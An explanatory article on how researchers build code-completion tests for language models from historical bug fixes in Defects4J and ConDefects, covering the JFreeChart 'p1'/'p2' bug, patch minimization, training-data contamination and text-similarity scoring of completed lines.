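# Testing code-writing models on past bug fixes: how the tasks are built, and how contamination and selection distort the results

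## Why past bug fixes are used to test models that write code

When programmers fix a bug, the project's history usually keeps the code from just before and just after the fix. Researchers use these pairs to test language models that write code. In the simplest version of the test, they cut a program off just before the line that contained the bug, have a model write the next line, and check whether it matches the original bug, the fix, or neither.

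### How a project records a bug and its fix

Most projects keep their code in a repository, which stores the current files and their earlier versions. A programmer changes the code by making a commit, a set of changes with a date, an author and a short message. Each commit links to the one before it, so anyone with access can recover the files from before and after any change. A bug report is a user's or developer's description of something the program does wrong, and a fix is a commit that corrects it. The code before the fix is the pre-fix version and the code after it is the fixed version. Together they make a bug-fix pair. A historical bug is faulty code that a programmer actually wrote and someone later corrected.

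Projects also keep tests, which are small programs that run a piece of the code and check the result against the expected one. After a change, developers rerun all of the project's tests, called its test suite, to see whether they have broken anything. When they fix a bug, they often add a test that fails on the pre-fix version and passes on the fixed version. Researchers can later use this triggering test to confirm that the bug existed and that the fix removed it.

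JFreeChart, a free library for drawing charts in the Java programming language, once had a bug that takes up a single character. The library contains a method (a piece of code that other code can call by name) that decides whether two shapes are equal. Each shape is a path, an outline of lines and curves, and the method receives the two paths under the names `p1` and `p2`. The project's leader, Gilbert, in *ShapeUtils.java*, gives the corrected method. It first compares the paths' winding rules, a setting that determines which areas count as inside the outline. Then it creates an iterator for each path, an object that steps through the segments one at a time, and it returns "false" at the first segment where the two differ. In the pre-fix version, the two iterators came from these lines:

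```
PathIterator iterator1 = p1.getPathIterator(null);
PathIterator iterator2 = p1.getPathIterator(null);
```

The second line should have `p2` where it has `p1`. As written, the method compares the first path with itself and never finds a difference. Kolb (2008), in *#868 JCommon 1.0.12 ShapeUtilities.equal(path1,path2)*, reported the same fault in JCommon, a companion library. Any two paths with the same winding rule counted as equal, so a triangle could equal a star. Gilbert replied three days later that he had fixed it, and that rerunning the tests had then exposed a second bug, in the code that converts paths to a storable form and back. Presumably a test had been comparing a path with its restored copy, and the faulty comparison had hidden the second bug by always treating the two as equal.

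In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, the code leading up to that second line. It wrote `p1` again, although the correction had been public for well over a decade. (They give the file's name as Generator.java, but in JFreeChart's source the method is in ShapeUtils.java.) Their tasks came mainly from Defects4J, a collection of bug-fix pairs from open-source Java projects. An early version contains 395 bugs, 26 of them from JFreeChart, according to *Dissection of a Bug Dataset* (2018). Across seven models, they found that correct and buggy completions were about equally common. Those models are now old, and most published results of this kind concern systems from 2023 to 2025.

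### How a language model continues code

A language model handles text as tokens, chunks that may be a whole word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. For any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, either the most probable or one from a weighted draw, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A line of code takes perhaps a dozen such steps. If *c* stands for the code so far and *t*₁ to *t*ₙ for the tokens of the new line, the probability of the whole line is a product with one factor per step:

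P(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ | *c*) = P(*t*₁ | *c*) × P(*t*₂ | *c*, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *c*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

In the JFreeChart case, the historical bug and the fix have the same text until the choice between `p1` and `p2`, so which one a model writes depends almost entirely on that choice. The procedure doesn't run the program or check for errors unless someone adds a stage that does.

The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Much of the code in that text comes from public repositories, which contain old mistakes as well as their corrections. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) traced the nearly 583 million file versions in The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models, through the histories of almost all public projects. About 17 percent had a newer version somewhere,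 and about 17 percent of those had been replaced in a commit whose message contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error". That makes roughly 3 percent of the collection, or some 17 million outdated files with a known correction. The keyword search is crude, and three of the twenty commits they checked by hand were not clearly fixes, but the order of magnitude is probably right. Copying adds to the problem, because about 15 percent of the file versions also appeared in other projects, where a fix to the original may never arrive.

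Jahanshahi and Mockus assume that these files make models write worse code to some degree, but they note that direct evidence is lacking, which is one reason to test models on historical bugs.

A model's training data contains little or nothing from after its training cutoff. The JFreeChart fix dates from 2008, before the cutoff of any model in these studies, so both versions of the line could have been in the data. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data contamination, or data leakage. Memorization means that the model reproduces training text from memory instead of working out the answer. Contamination can distort a result even without memorization. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares contamination to giving students the questions and solutions before an exam, which helps even those who don't learn the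 answers by heart. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real Python projects, and found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the human-written fix or verbatim details of the problem description for some tasks.

GPT-3.5's `p1` may have come from memory in this way, or the model may have repeated it from the line just above, which ends in `p1.getPathIterator(null)`. A model that had never been trained on JFreeChart could do the same. The original programmer may well have copied the first line too and changed only one of the two names.

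### Completion, infilling, repair and generation

Researchers can turn one bug-fix pair into several different tasks, depending on what they put in the prompt.

| Task | What the model receives | In the JFreeChart case |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The code before a given point | Everything above the `iterator2` line |
| Infilling | The code before and after a gap | The same, plus the loop that compares the two iterators |
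| Program repair | The buggy code and a request to correct it | The faulty line itself, perhaps with Kolb's report |
| Whole-program generation | A description of what the program should do | A request for code that decides whether two paths are equal |

When a model outputs an old bug, what that shows depends on whether the task is program repair or completion. In repair, the bug is already in the prompt, so the model has failed to spot or correct it. In completion, the prompt contains neither the faulty line nor any warning that there was a bug, so the mistake has to come from the model, either from memory or from the same kind of slip the programmer made. Guo and colleagues withheld each bug's history because they wanted to see how models behave on code that has had bugs, not how well they repair a known bug.

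Infilling is similar to completion, but the model also sees the code after the gap, which can reveal the intention. In JFreeChart, for example, a later loop checks whether segments from `iterator1` and `iterator2` match, which would be pointless if both iterators traversed the same path.

Program repair often involves much more than a single line. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) defines a bug as the combination of a repository with faulty code, a description of the fault's symptoms, and tests that can verify a fix. An agent, meaning a model with tools for opening files, editing them and running commands, gets the repository and the description, and it succeeds if its changes make the tests pass. Whole-program generation also depends on tests, because a new program may share no lines with the buggy or the fixed version, and comparing the text would then reveal very little.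 A model that writes `p1` when completing code might still correct the line immediately when a user shows it the method and asks what is wrong, so a score on one of these tasks is a poor guide to the others.

### Recorded bugs and invented ones

Researchers can create bugs instead of searching old repositories for them. The traditional method is mutation, in which software makes a small change to correct code, such as swapping one operator or variable for another. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) notes that millions of faults can be seeded in almost any program, whereas research on automatic repair relied on a few dozen to a few hundred real ones.

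Tests on invented bugs can mislead, however. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained a classifier to recognise functions that use the wrong variable, the same kind of error as in the JFreeChart line. They trained it on random invented examples, and it was close to perfect on new examples made the same way. On real bugs from GitHub, its recall (the share of bugs it caught) was 56 percent lower. The classifier was small by present standards, but much newer work shows a similar difference. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models reviewed code for chip designs and missed 28 of 504 real bugs, against 9 of 504 mutants on the same designs. The "real" bugs were errors that language models made while writing the code, so the result compares accidental errors with planted ones but doesn't cover human errors.

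A language model can also plant bugs on request. Sonwane and colleagues found that bugs made this way clustered in a few categories, and they described them as far simpler than those in real projects. Their results support the first claim better than the second, because Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 54.6 percent of the planted bugs but 63.5 percent of a set that came from human edits.

Invented bugs may also be getting more realistic. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reversed 13,407 real fixes, so that each showed correct code becoming buggy, and trained a model on them to insert bugs into new programs. Three software engineers then compared the model's bugs with real ones from SWE-bench Verified and judged which they would be more likely to meet in practice. They chose the invented bug in 55.9 percent of cases for one version of the method and 61.2 percent for another. Three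 judges is a small number, but the result makes it hard to argue that invented bugs are inherently unrealistic.

No programmer ever made the invented bugs, and before the experiment they weren't in any public repository where a model could have learned them. Only recorded bugs can therefore show whether models repeat the errors of the people whose code they learned from. A recorded bug also comes with a correction that the project's maintainers accepted, which researchers can compare with the model's line. Because the collections are public, another group can run the same tasks on another model and compare the results. Guo and colleagues add that it is hard to tell in advance which code is prone to bugs, but a bug that someone has already found and fixed is at least solid evidence.

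### Two doubts about the results

These tests are repeatable because the bug fixes are public, but that also means the answers may be in the model's training data. The training data may include the buggy version as well as the fix, so contamination could raise or lower a score, depending on which version appears and how often. Recorded bugs also may not represent code at large. They are the mistakes that somebody noticed and fixed, and they are rare. He and colleagues cite an estimate of about 2,000 correct programs for every buggy one, and when they added a large amount of correct code to their test to imitate this imbalance, only 3 percent of their classifier's alarms were correct. The rest of the code may contain bugs too. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 58 percent of the file versions in The Stack v2 had never changed after their creation, which they take as a sign of little use. A line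 in such a file may have no recorded bug only because nobody has ever looked for one.

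## How Defects4J and ConDefects pair buggy code with its fix

Guo and colleagues ran their main experiment on Defects4J, then repeated it on a second collection, ConDefects. The bugs in ConDefects come from programming contests, where people often submit a wrong program before a right one. The two collections differ in what counts as a bug, which changes belong to its fix and what the buggy file looks like.

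### How a bug gets into Defects4J

Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) built *Defects4J* to supply real bugs for research on software testing, where most people used invented ones. The existing collections were small or awkward to use. One held 35 real Java bugs without tests. Another, iBugs, held 223 with tests, but it left each fix mixed with the programmer's other changes in the same commit. The first release of Defects4J had 357 bugs from five projects, and the maintainers have added more by much the same procedure.

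The Defects4J maintainers start from a project's issue tracker, a public list of bug reports and requests, each with an identifier. Programmers who fix a reported bug usually put its identifier in the commit message, so a script can match the two. For Commons Lang, a library of general-purpose Java functions, the script looks for "LANG-" followed by a number, according to the Defects4J mining instructions. For JFreeChart, the maintainers instead compiled the list by hand. Bugs fixed without a report are mostly left out. Just and colleagues also noticed that developers label corrections to documentation, settings and faulty tests as "bug fixes", so a commit qualifies only if it changes the program's source code.

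The maintainers then compile the code from before and after the commit, which means translating it into a form the computer can run. They drop old versions that no longer compile, often because outside code they depend on has disappeared. They run the fixed version's tests on the fixed version and discard any that fail, since a test that fails even after the fix can't reveal the bug. Most of the versions in the first release came with failing tests. The maintainers also discard tests that pass on one run and fail on another. If at least one remaining test fails on the earlier code, the bug has its triggering test, and a person reads the error message to make sure the cause wasn't a missing file or some other accident. Defects4J runs every test in the Los Angeles time zone because, according to the Defects4J repository, tests may fail unexpectedly in other time zones.

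The slowest step is removing changes that have nothing to do with the bug. Programmers often tidy up or add a feature in the same commit as a fix, and a test written for the new feature would fail on the old code even if the old code had no bug. The maintainers therefore manually trim the patch, which is a file listing the lines to delete and insert. The instructions in Defects4J's *Patch Minimization Guide* are to remove changes to spacing and comments, new features that the fix doesn't need, and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

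Some rules require judgement. A new method stays in the patch if the fix depends on it. Repeated corrections of the same mistake also stay, even where no test covers them. One patch from Commons Collections, a library of data structures, has six similar changes, only one of which triggers the test. In a bug from Closure Compiler, a tool that optimises JavaScript, several deleted lines look irrelevant. When the maintainers left them out of the patch, the same tests failed but with different results, so they put the lines back. After each edit, a script checks that everything still compiles and that the list of triggering tests hasn't changed.

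A project description for the MSCA PF Bootcamp (2025), a training event for research proposals, says this work takes hundreds of hours and is prone to errors. It is also hard to automate. *Extracting Concise Bug-Fixing Patches from Human-Written Patches in Version Control Systems* (2021) describes BugBuilder, which detects refactorings and separates them from the fix. BugBuilder produced a complete and concise patch for about 40 percent of 809 bug-fixing commits from Defects4J.

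### The buggy version is a reconstruction

For each bug, Defects4J stores the cleaned patch and the identifiers of the commits in the project's own history, rather than two copies of the program. Each bug has a number. For bug 1 in Commons Lang, for example, researchers request version "1b" to get the buggy code or "1f" to get the fixed code. The software fetches the commit that fixed the bug for both versions, then applies the patch if the request was for "1b". The maintainers store the patch in reverse, so applying it removes the fix.

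The stored buggy version is therefore made from the fixed version. It can differ from the commit that really came before. Just and colleagues say so openly: they record the earlier commit only so that others can reproduce their work. In outline:

fixed version = earlier commit + unrelated changes + correction

stored buggy version = fixed version − correction = earlier commit + unrelated changes

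One of the worked examples in the guide is bug 19 from Commons Collections, which affects the class `MultiKey`. This class combines several keys into one and stores a hash code, a number that lets a program find the object quickly. A saved hash code can be wrong after another run of the program loads the object, so the fix was to recompute it on loading. In the same commit, the programmer moved the code that computes the hash code into its own method, `calculateHashCode`. The maintainers treated that move as refactoring and removed it from the patch.

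| | Earlier commit | Stored buggy version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the method `calculateHashCode` | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computes the hash code again on loading | No | No | Yes |
| Comments | Old | New | New |

The middle column describes a file that probably never existed in the project, because it contains both the bug and a method and comments from the day of the fix.

The phrase "the code just before the fix" is therefore accurate for the faulty line but may be inaccurate for the code around it. Even the line can be a mixture if the programmer corrected a mistake and changed the notation at the same time. Where a commit contained only the fix, the reconstruction matches the earlier commit exactly, and programmers in some of the projects already usually kept such commits small. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the bugs are affected.

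In a completion task, the prompt can therefore contain text the original programmer didn't have. A programmer who corrects a line often adds a comment above it explaining what the line has to do. The maintainers leave changes to comments out of the patch, so the new comment stays in the buggy file. A model that reads the file down to the faulty line gets a hint, which would make its task a little easier than the programmer's. The leftover comment also complicates a search for the bug in training data, because the data may contain the earlier commit, with the same mistake, but not the stored file. The Defects4J software gives the identifier of the earlier commit for every bug, so researchers could fetch the file from that commit and run the task again to check whether the results change.

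### Why the number of bugs varies

Studies that use Defects4J report different totals, mostly because the collection has grown.

| Release | Bugs | Projects | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release, 2014 | 357 | 5 | JFreeChart, Closure Compiler, Commons Math, Commons Lang and Joda-Time |
| In use by 2018 | 395 | 6 | 38 bugs from Mockito, a tool for writing tests |
| 1.5, 2019 | 438 | 6 | 43 more bugs from Closure Compiler |
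| 2.0, around 2020 | 835 | 17 | 11 new projects |
| 3.0.1, current | 854 | 17 | 24 bugs restored, 5 withdrawn |

The second row uses the date of *Dissection of a Bug Dataset*, and the date for version 1.5 comes from *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024), which used that version's 438 bugs. A copy of the Defects4J repository from that period also includes 315 more bugs as work in progress, with a warning that only one maintainer had minimized them and that their patches might still change. These made up most of the next expansion, which Gay and Just called recent and substantial in *Defects4J as a Challenge Case for the Search-Based Software Engineering Community* (2020). Version 2.0 also added bugs from Gson and Jsoup, libraries for reading data and web pages.

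The collection can also lose bugs, because a test that once exposed a bug may stop working under a newer release of Java. The maintainers then mark the bug as deprecated and don't reuse its number, because published papers refer to bugs by number. Another copy of the Defects4J repository lists 29 bugs, 24 of them from Commons Collections, as deprecated under the version of Java used after the 2.0 release. Version 3 moved to Java 11, under which those 24 work again and five others stopped working, so the total rose from 835 to 854.

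Guo and colleagues write that they used version 2.0 of Defects4J and that it has 697 bugs from 16 projects. They don't explain why this is 138 bugs and one project short of the official 835 and 17. Leaving out one project wouldn't account for the difference, because no project in that release had exactly 138 bugs. Perhaps some versions failed to download or compile on their machines. They later narrowed the set to 546 bugs for their tasks, and the discrepancy doesn't show that anything is wrong with those. But someone who applies their stated criterion to version 2.0 may well end up with a different set, so it would be safer to start from the data they published with the paper.

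### ConDefects and the contestants' failed attempts

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) created *ConDefects* to address contamination, looking for code from after September 2021, when the original ChatGPT's training data ended. Whether the code is still newer than the model being tested depends on the model. Three of the four researchers, Li, Zhang and Liu, later worked on the study by Guo and colleagues, so the second dataset in that study came partly from the same people.

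ConDefects takes its code from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site. When a contestant submits a program for a task, the site runs it on a set of inputs, compares the outputs with the expected ones and returns a verdict, such as "accepted" or "wrong answer". Contestants can correct the program and submit again, so the site accumulates a series of attempts by the same person at the same task.

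Suppose the task is to read a list of numbers and print the largest difference between two neighbours. One contestant eventually submits this Python program, and the site accepts it:

```
n = int(input())
a = list(map(int, input().split()))
best = 0
for i in range(n - 1):
    best = max(best, abs(a[i + 1] - a[i]))
print(best)
```

The program goes through the list, compares each number with the next one and remembers the largest difference so far. This invented contestant needed four attempts, which differ only in the two lines of the loop:

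| Attempt | Range of the loop | Difference | Verdict | Use in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `range(n - 2)` | `a[i + 1] - a[i]` | Wrong answer | None, two faulty statements |
| 2 | `range(n - 2)` | `abs(a[i + 1] - a[i])` | Wrong answer | Buggy version |
| 3 | `range(1, n)` | `abs(a[i + 1] - a[i])` | Runtime error | None, the program crashed |
| 4 | `range(n - 1)` | `abs(a[i + 1] - a[i])` | Accepted | Fixed version |

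Wu and colleagues sort the attempts from last to first and start with the final accepted program. Attempt 3 differs from it by one statement, but it crashes by reading past the end of the list, and their rule covers only wrong answers. Attempt 2 runs without crashing but stops one pair too early, so it gives a wrong answer whenever the largest difference is between the last two numbers. Changing `n - 2` to `n - 1` corrects it, and it forms a bug-fix pair with the accepted program. Attempt 1 also fails to ignore the sign of the difference. Repairing it would take two changes, so they leave it out.

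In ConDefects, the buggy version is a program that a contestant submitted, with its original comments and surrounding code. No one has to decide by hand which changes belong to the fix, because the rule accepts only pairs with a single faulty statement. A pair may still omit intermediate attempts. In the example, the contestant tried something else between the buggy version and the fixed one, and the dataset does not include that attempt.

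To build ConDefects, Wu and colleagues began with 1,095 tasks from October 2021 to September 2023 and about 110,000 submissions in Java and Python, of which about 56,000 were correct. For each correct submission, they looked for a wrong answer by the same user to the same task with exactly one faulty statement. If they found none, they dropped both the correct program and the incorrect ones. This left 1,254 pairs in Java and 1,625 in Python, about one for every twenty correct submissions. The pairs come from 645 tasks, of which 358 have programs in both languages. Each pair comes with a label file that gives the number of the faulty line.

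### Choosing pairs by date and difficulty

Someone testing a model with a known training cutoff can use the ConDefects software to select pairs dated after it. The software uses the date of the contest task rather than the individual submission. This is the cautious choice, because nobody could have submitted a solution before the task was public, though a user may have written one long afterwards.

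The difficulty filter uses estimates based on contestants' ratings, which rise and fall with their results. A task's difficulty is the rating at which a contestant would have an even chance of solving it, as estimated by a statistical model. Wu and colleagues call a task easy up to 400, medium up to 1,300 and hard above that, with a maximum of 3,581. Eight tasks have no usable estimate. Researchers can use the filter to check whether a model's mistakes come only from hard tasks.

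A June 2024 update to the ConDefects repository added tasks up to that month, bringing the total to 2,045 Java programs and 2,864 Python programs, about 70 percent more than before. The repository's notes still open with the old totals, and its instructions for the date filter still end at September 2023. The conference version of the paper, *ConDefects* (2024), came out a month after the update but also gives the old totals. Its title calls the collection "a complementary dataset" instead of "a new dataset", as the earlier title did. A study that names only "ConDefects" could therefore have used either edition, which matters to anyone who needs the most recent code.

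The newer Java programs are also much longer. The average Java program had 181 lines in 2023 and 259 after the update. If all the old programs are still there, the added ones must average about 380 lines, which is long for a contest answer. Contestants often paste a personal library of helper functions into every program, whether or not the task needs them, which is probably why the average Java program in the updated set has 22 functions. In a completion task, much of the code above the faulty line may therefore be unrelated to it.

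### What kind of code each collection contains

| | Defects4J | ConDefects |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Developers of open-source software | Individual contestants |
| Languages | Java | Java and Python |
| Size of a program | 22,000 to 96,000 lines in the first five projects | On average 181 lines in Java and 41 in Python (2023 edition) |
| Bugs | Faults that somebody reported, some with fixes of many lines | One faulty statement that leads to a wrong answer |
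| Buggy version | The fixed version with the correction taken out | An earlier submission |
| Tests | The project's own, 2,205 to 7,927 per project in the first five | The contest's inputs and expected outputs |
| Dates | The first 357 bugs from before mid-2014, others later | Tasks from October 2021 to September 2023, since extended to June 2024 |

Guo and colleagues chose Defects4J partly because its bugs appeared in official releases and are often subtle. A contest bug usually lasts only until the site judges the submission, and the programmer is working against the clock on code that nobody else has to read or maintain. The bug may come from misunderstanding the task, which seldom happens in the same way with a chart library. Some errors occur in both settings. The JFreeChart programmer who wrote `p1` instead of `p2` could have made the same mistake in a contest.

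The datasets also differ in how much of the relevant code is in the same file as the faulty line. A contest program is complete in one file, so a prompt with everything above the faulty line contains most of what the contestant had to work with, apart from the task description. A file from Commons Math or Closure Compiler refers to classes in many other files. If the prompt contains only that file, the model has to infer how those classes behave or rely on having memorized them in training.

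The two collections also use tests differently. Defects4J includes a bug only if a test triggers it, and that test, which programmers often write after somebody has reported the bug, targets one particular fault. ConDefects relies on AtCoder's test inputs, which are the same for everyone who attempts a task and have to catch whatever mistakes contestants might make.

### The same bug-finding method on both

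Wu and colleagues compared the collections with an older technique that involves no language model. Fault localization is the task of finding the statement that causes a program to fail. Their method runs the tests, records which statements each test executes, and gives a high score to statements that run mostly in failing tests. They used the Ochiai formula, a common choice:

score(*s*) = *f*(*s*) / √( *F* × ( *f*(*s*) + *p*(*s*) ) )

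Here *f*(*s*) is the number of failing tests that execute the statement *s*, *p*(*s*) is the number of passing tests that execute it, and *F* is the total number of failing tests. A statement that runs in every failing test and no passing test gets the maximum score of 1.

Suppose a library has 2,000 tests and four of them fail. If five tests execute the faulty statement, including the four that fail, the statement scores 4 / √(4 × 5), or about 0.89. A statement that every test executes scores 4 / √(4 × 2,000), or about 0.04, and ranks far lower. The invented contest program has ten tests, four of which fail. Every list is at least three numbers long, so each test executes every line. All the lines therefore score 4 / √(4 × 10), or about 0.63, and the formula can't rank one above another.

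The results on the real programs were worse for ConDefects:

| The faulty statement was among the | ConDefects, 944 programs | Defects4J, 306 versions |
|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 5.72% | 14.71% |
| First 3 | 20.34% | 39.54% |
| First 5 | 36.86% | 46.41% |

The faulty statement ranked first in 54 contest programs and in 45 versions from Defects4J. The difference in rates is too large to be chance, and it is surprising at first because a contest program has far fewer lines to choose from. The likely explanation, as in the invented example, is that contest programs tend to run most of their code on every input, whereas a test in a large library usually runs a small part of it. Wu and colleagues conclude only that researchers should evaluate such methods on more than one dataset. The Ochiai formula uses only the record of which lines ran, whereas a person or a language model can read the code,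 so the low score on contest programs doesn't mean that their bugs are harder for either to recognise.

The comparison also leaves out programs that didn't compile. Wu and colleagues could compile only 944 of the 1,254 Java programs in ConDefects, about three quarters. The other 310 must have compiled on AtCoder, since the site had to run them to judge their answers wrong. The paper doesn't give a cause, but the ConDefects software requires Java 8, released in 2014, which can't compile programs that use newer language features. For Defects4J, they compiled 306 of 438 versions, although the maintainers had verified every one under Java 7. (The paper calls this set "V1.0", but 438 is the count for version 1.5.) If the programs that failed to compile differ from the rest, for example because they are more recent, the percentages could shift somewhat. A completion task scored by comparing text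 could include these programs, because it only requires cutting each one off above the faulty line, not compiling it.

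## Turning a bug fix into a line-completion task

Guo and colleagues made one completion task out of each suitable bug in Defects4J. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Choose a bug whose fix changes existing lines. Leave out fixes that add or delete code, because they offer no pair of lines to compare.
2. Open the buggy version of the file and cut it just before the first faulty line. If the bug is on line 50, keep lines 1 to 49.
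3. Give the model this text and let it continue.
4. Keep the first line the model writes and discard the rest.
5. Compare that line with the faulty line and with the corrected one, and put it in one of five categories.

This gave them 546 tasks. *Dissection of a Bug Dataset* places the JFreeChart bug with `p1` and `p2` on line 275 of its file, so the prompt for that task would be the 274 lines above it.

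Chat models expect a request rather than a bare piece of code, so the researchers put a short instruction before the code. They asked for only the continuation, without comments or repetition of the existing code. Chat models sometimes still open with a polite sentence or a formatting mark. The paper doesn't describe removing such openings, and if they weren't removed, the procedure would treat them as the model's line of code.

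Each model did every task five times, since the choice of tokens is partly random. Guo and colleagues report a single count per category and don't explain how they combined the five runs. They also don't say whether they limited how much of a long file the models received in the main experiment. In a side experiment with GPT-3.5, they tried prompts of different lengths and judged 600 tokens, perhaps fifty or sixty lines of Java, to be the best compromise between quality and cost.

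They give two reasons for keeping only one line. Programmers mostly use completion a line at a time, and they write that 76.76 percent of the patches in Defects4J are single-line. That figure is doubtful. *Dissection of a Bug Dataset* found a median of four lines per patch among the first 395 bugs, and at most a quarter of the patches involved just one line. Even if every bug added since then had a one-line fix, the share of single-line patches in version 2.0 would be below two thirds. The share among the 546 tasks may well be higher, because fixes that add or delete code are excluded. But where a fix changes several lines, a model can match the first corrected line and still be far from a working program. Guo and colleagues later repeated the experiment with two lines.

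### Choosing a normal line

A model might do badly on any line of these files, including lines that never had a bug. For comparison, Guo and colleagues paired each bug-prone line with a normal line from the same file that had the same kind of structure, such as the condition of an `if` statement or a `while` loop. If the file had no match, they searched the next files in the dataset. They don't say how they chose among several matches, and a long Java file can easily have dozens of `if` statements.

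A normal line has only one version, so the model's line gets a single score for its similarity to the real line and can't be bug-identical or bug-close. If the model writes almost the right condition but with the wrong operator, that counts as correct-close on a normal line but could count as bug-close on a bug-prone line. Only the share of exact matches means the same thing for both kinds of line.

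### What the cut removes

The cut removes the rest of the method and everything below it in the file. The prompt also leaves out the project's other files, its tests and the bug report. In the JFreeChart case, the model was not given Kolb's description of how the comparison went wrong.

People who repair bugs depend heavily on this kind of information. In *Can defects be fixed with weak test suites?*, Jiang and Xiong (2017) randomly picked 50 bugs from Defects4J, ten from each of the first five projects. Jiang, a doctoral student with four years' experience in Java, tried to repair them using only the source code and the tests, with up to five hours per bug. He did not know the projects or read their documentation. He correctly patched 42 of the bugs. Five more patches passed the tests but fixed only part of the problem, and he could not repair the other three bugs.

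Jiang and Xiong then listed the strategies that had worked. Jiang could rule out any statement that the failing test never ran. When a program crashed, he traced the error message back to its cause, and sometimes he compared a failing test with a similar one that passed. None of this is possible in a completion task. Other strategies needed only the text, some of which is above the faulty line. For one bug in Joda-Time, a date and time library, the method's comment gave the valid range of hours as −23 to 23, and the patch followed directly from that. A comment like this would still be in the prompt after the cut.

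Jiang's task is only loosely comparable to line completion, because Jiang knew each program had a bug and had to find it, while a model only has to write one good line. Guo and colleagues didn't give their tasks to any programmers, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

One of the three bugs that Jiang failed to fix is in Commons Math and concerns numerical precision. The faulty and corrected expressions are mathematically equal, but the corrected one gives a more accurate result on a computer. A model that had learned the formula and wrote it in the usual way could easily reproduce the bug, and the code above might contain no sign of the problem.

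### When the code above fits both versions

In some tasks the right answer depends on code that the model hasn't written yet. Bug 1 from JFreeChart is in a method that builds the legend of a chart. The method fetches the chart's dataset and then checks whether there is one. In Java, `null` stands for a missing object, `==` means "is equal to" and `!=` means "is not equal to". The faulty line was `if (dataset != null) {`, and the fix changed the operator to `==`. In the current source code from JFree, the project behind JFreeChart, the check leads to an early exit:

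```
if (dataset == null) {
    return result;
}
int seriesCount = dataset.getRowCount();
```

At this point `result` is an empty legend. The method returns it unchanged if there is no data and otherwise fills it. With `!=` instead, the method returned an empty legend whenever there was data to show.

An edition of the file from about 2007, also from JFree, has the opposite operator in the same place, and there it is correct:

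```
if (dataset != null) {
    int seriesCount = dataset.getRowCount();
```

Here the code that fills the legend is inside the braces, so it runs only if there is data. The two lines just above the check are the same in both versions. Presumably somebody rearranged the method later and forgot to reverse the operator.

A model given only the code above the check can write either arrangement. If it writes `!=` and then fills the legend inside the braces, the program works. But the procedure keeps only the first line, which is identical to the historical bug. Keeping a second line wouldn't help much, because the two lines would still be closer to the buggy version than to the fixed one.

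The code above contains some hints. Two short methods just before the legend method each have the line `if (result == null) {`, and the legend method itself starts by returning early if the renderer doesn't belong to a chart. A model that imitated these would probably write `==`. But the 2007 edition has the same hints, and `!=` was correct in that edition.

This bug was also in Jiang and Xiong's sample. Jiang found it partly because the code broke a common convention, presumably by stopping when it had data and continuing when it had none. He also reversed the condition to see whether the failing test would pass, and he wrote the patch by imitating similar code nearby. Of these three techniques, a model in the completion task can only use imitation.

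The `iterator2` line is a much fairer test because the code above it leaves `p2` as the only sensible choice. Guo and colleagues don't report how many of their 546 tasks can be answered from the preceding code in this way.

### Scoring a line by its text

Guo and colleagues compared text instead of running the code because a file that stops after one new line can't run as a program. They could have put the line back into the complete file and run the triggering test, which would have worked well for `iterator2`. It wouldn't have helped with the legend, where the rest of the file was written for `==`. The test would reject `!=` even if the model would have gone on to write code that made it correct.

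They also rejected two existing measures of code similarity, CodeBLEU and CodeBERT score, because they considered these better suited to longer passages. Instead, they averaged two standard measures of string similarity.

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of characters that appears in both strings in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. The edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other. Dividing both by the length of the longer string puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting the edit distance from 1 makes it a measure of similarity:

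score(*w*, *v*) = ½ × [ *L*(*w*, *v*) / *m* + ( 1 − *D*(*w*, *v*) / *m* ) ]

Here *w* is the line the model wrote, *v* is the faulty or the corrected line, *L* is the length of their longest common subsequence, *D* is their edit distance, and *m* is the length of the longer line. Identical lines score 1, and lines with no characters in common score 0.

The end of the JFreeChart line, `iterator2 = p1.getPathIterator(null);`, has 37 characters. The buggy and fixed versions differ in one character, so their longest common subsequence has 36 characters and their edit distance is 1. Both halves of the formula give 36/37, so the score is 0.973.

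Now suppose that a model writes `iterator2 = p2.getIterator(null);`, with the right path but without the word "Path" in the name of the method. This line has 33 characters, all of which appear in the fix in the same order, and four insertions would complete it. Its score against the fix is 33/37, or 0.892. Against the bug it has one more wrong character, which gives 32/37, or 0.865. The table adds a few other lines that a model could write:

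| The model's line | Score against the bug | Score against the fix |
|---|---|---|
| `iterator2 = p1.getPathIterator(null);` | 1 | 0.973 |
| `iterator2 = p2.getPathIterator(null);` | 0.973 | 1 |
| `iterator2 = p2.getIterator(null);` | 0.865 | 0.892 |
| `iterator2 = p2.getPathIterator(new AffineTransform());` | 0.611 | 0.630 |
| `iterator2 = null;` | 0.459 | 0.459 |

The third line wouldn't compile, because Java's path objects have no method called `getIterator`. The correct name is `getPathIterator`, as shown in *Source for java.awt.geom.GeneralPath* from GNU Classpath, a free version of Java's standard library. The fourth line does the same thing as the fix. `getPathIterator` accepts a transformation to apply to the path, such as a rotation, and a new `AffineTransform` leaves every point where it is, just as `null` does. Yet the fourth line scores much lower against the fix than the third,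 because it uses more characters to do what the fix does.

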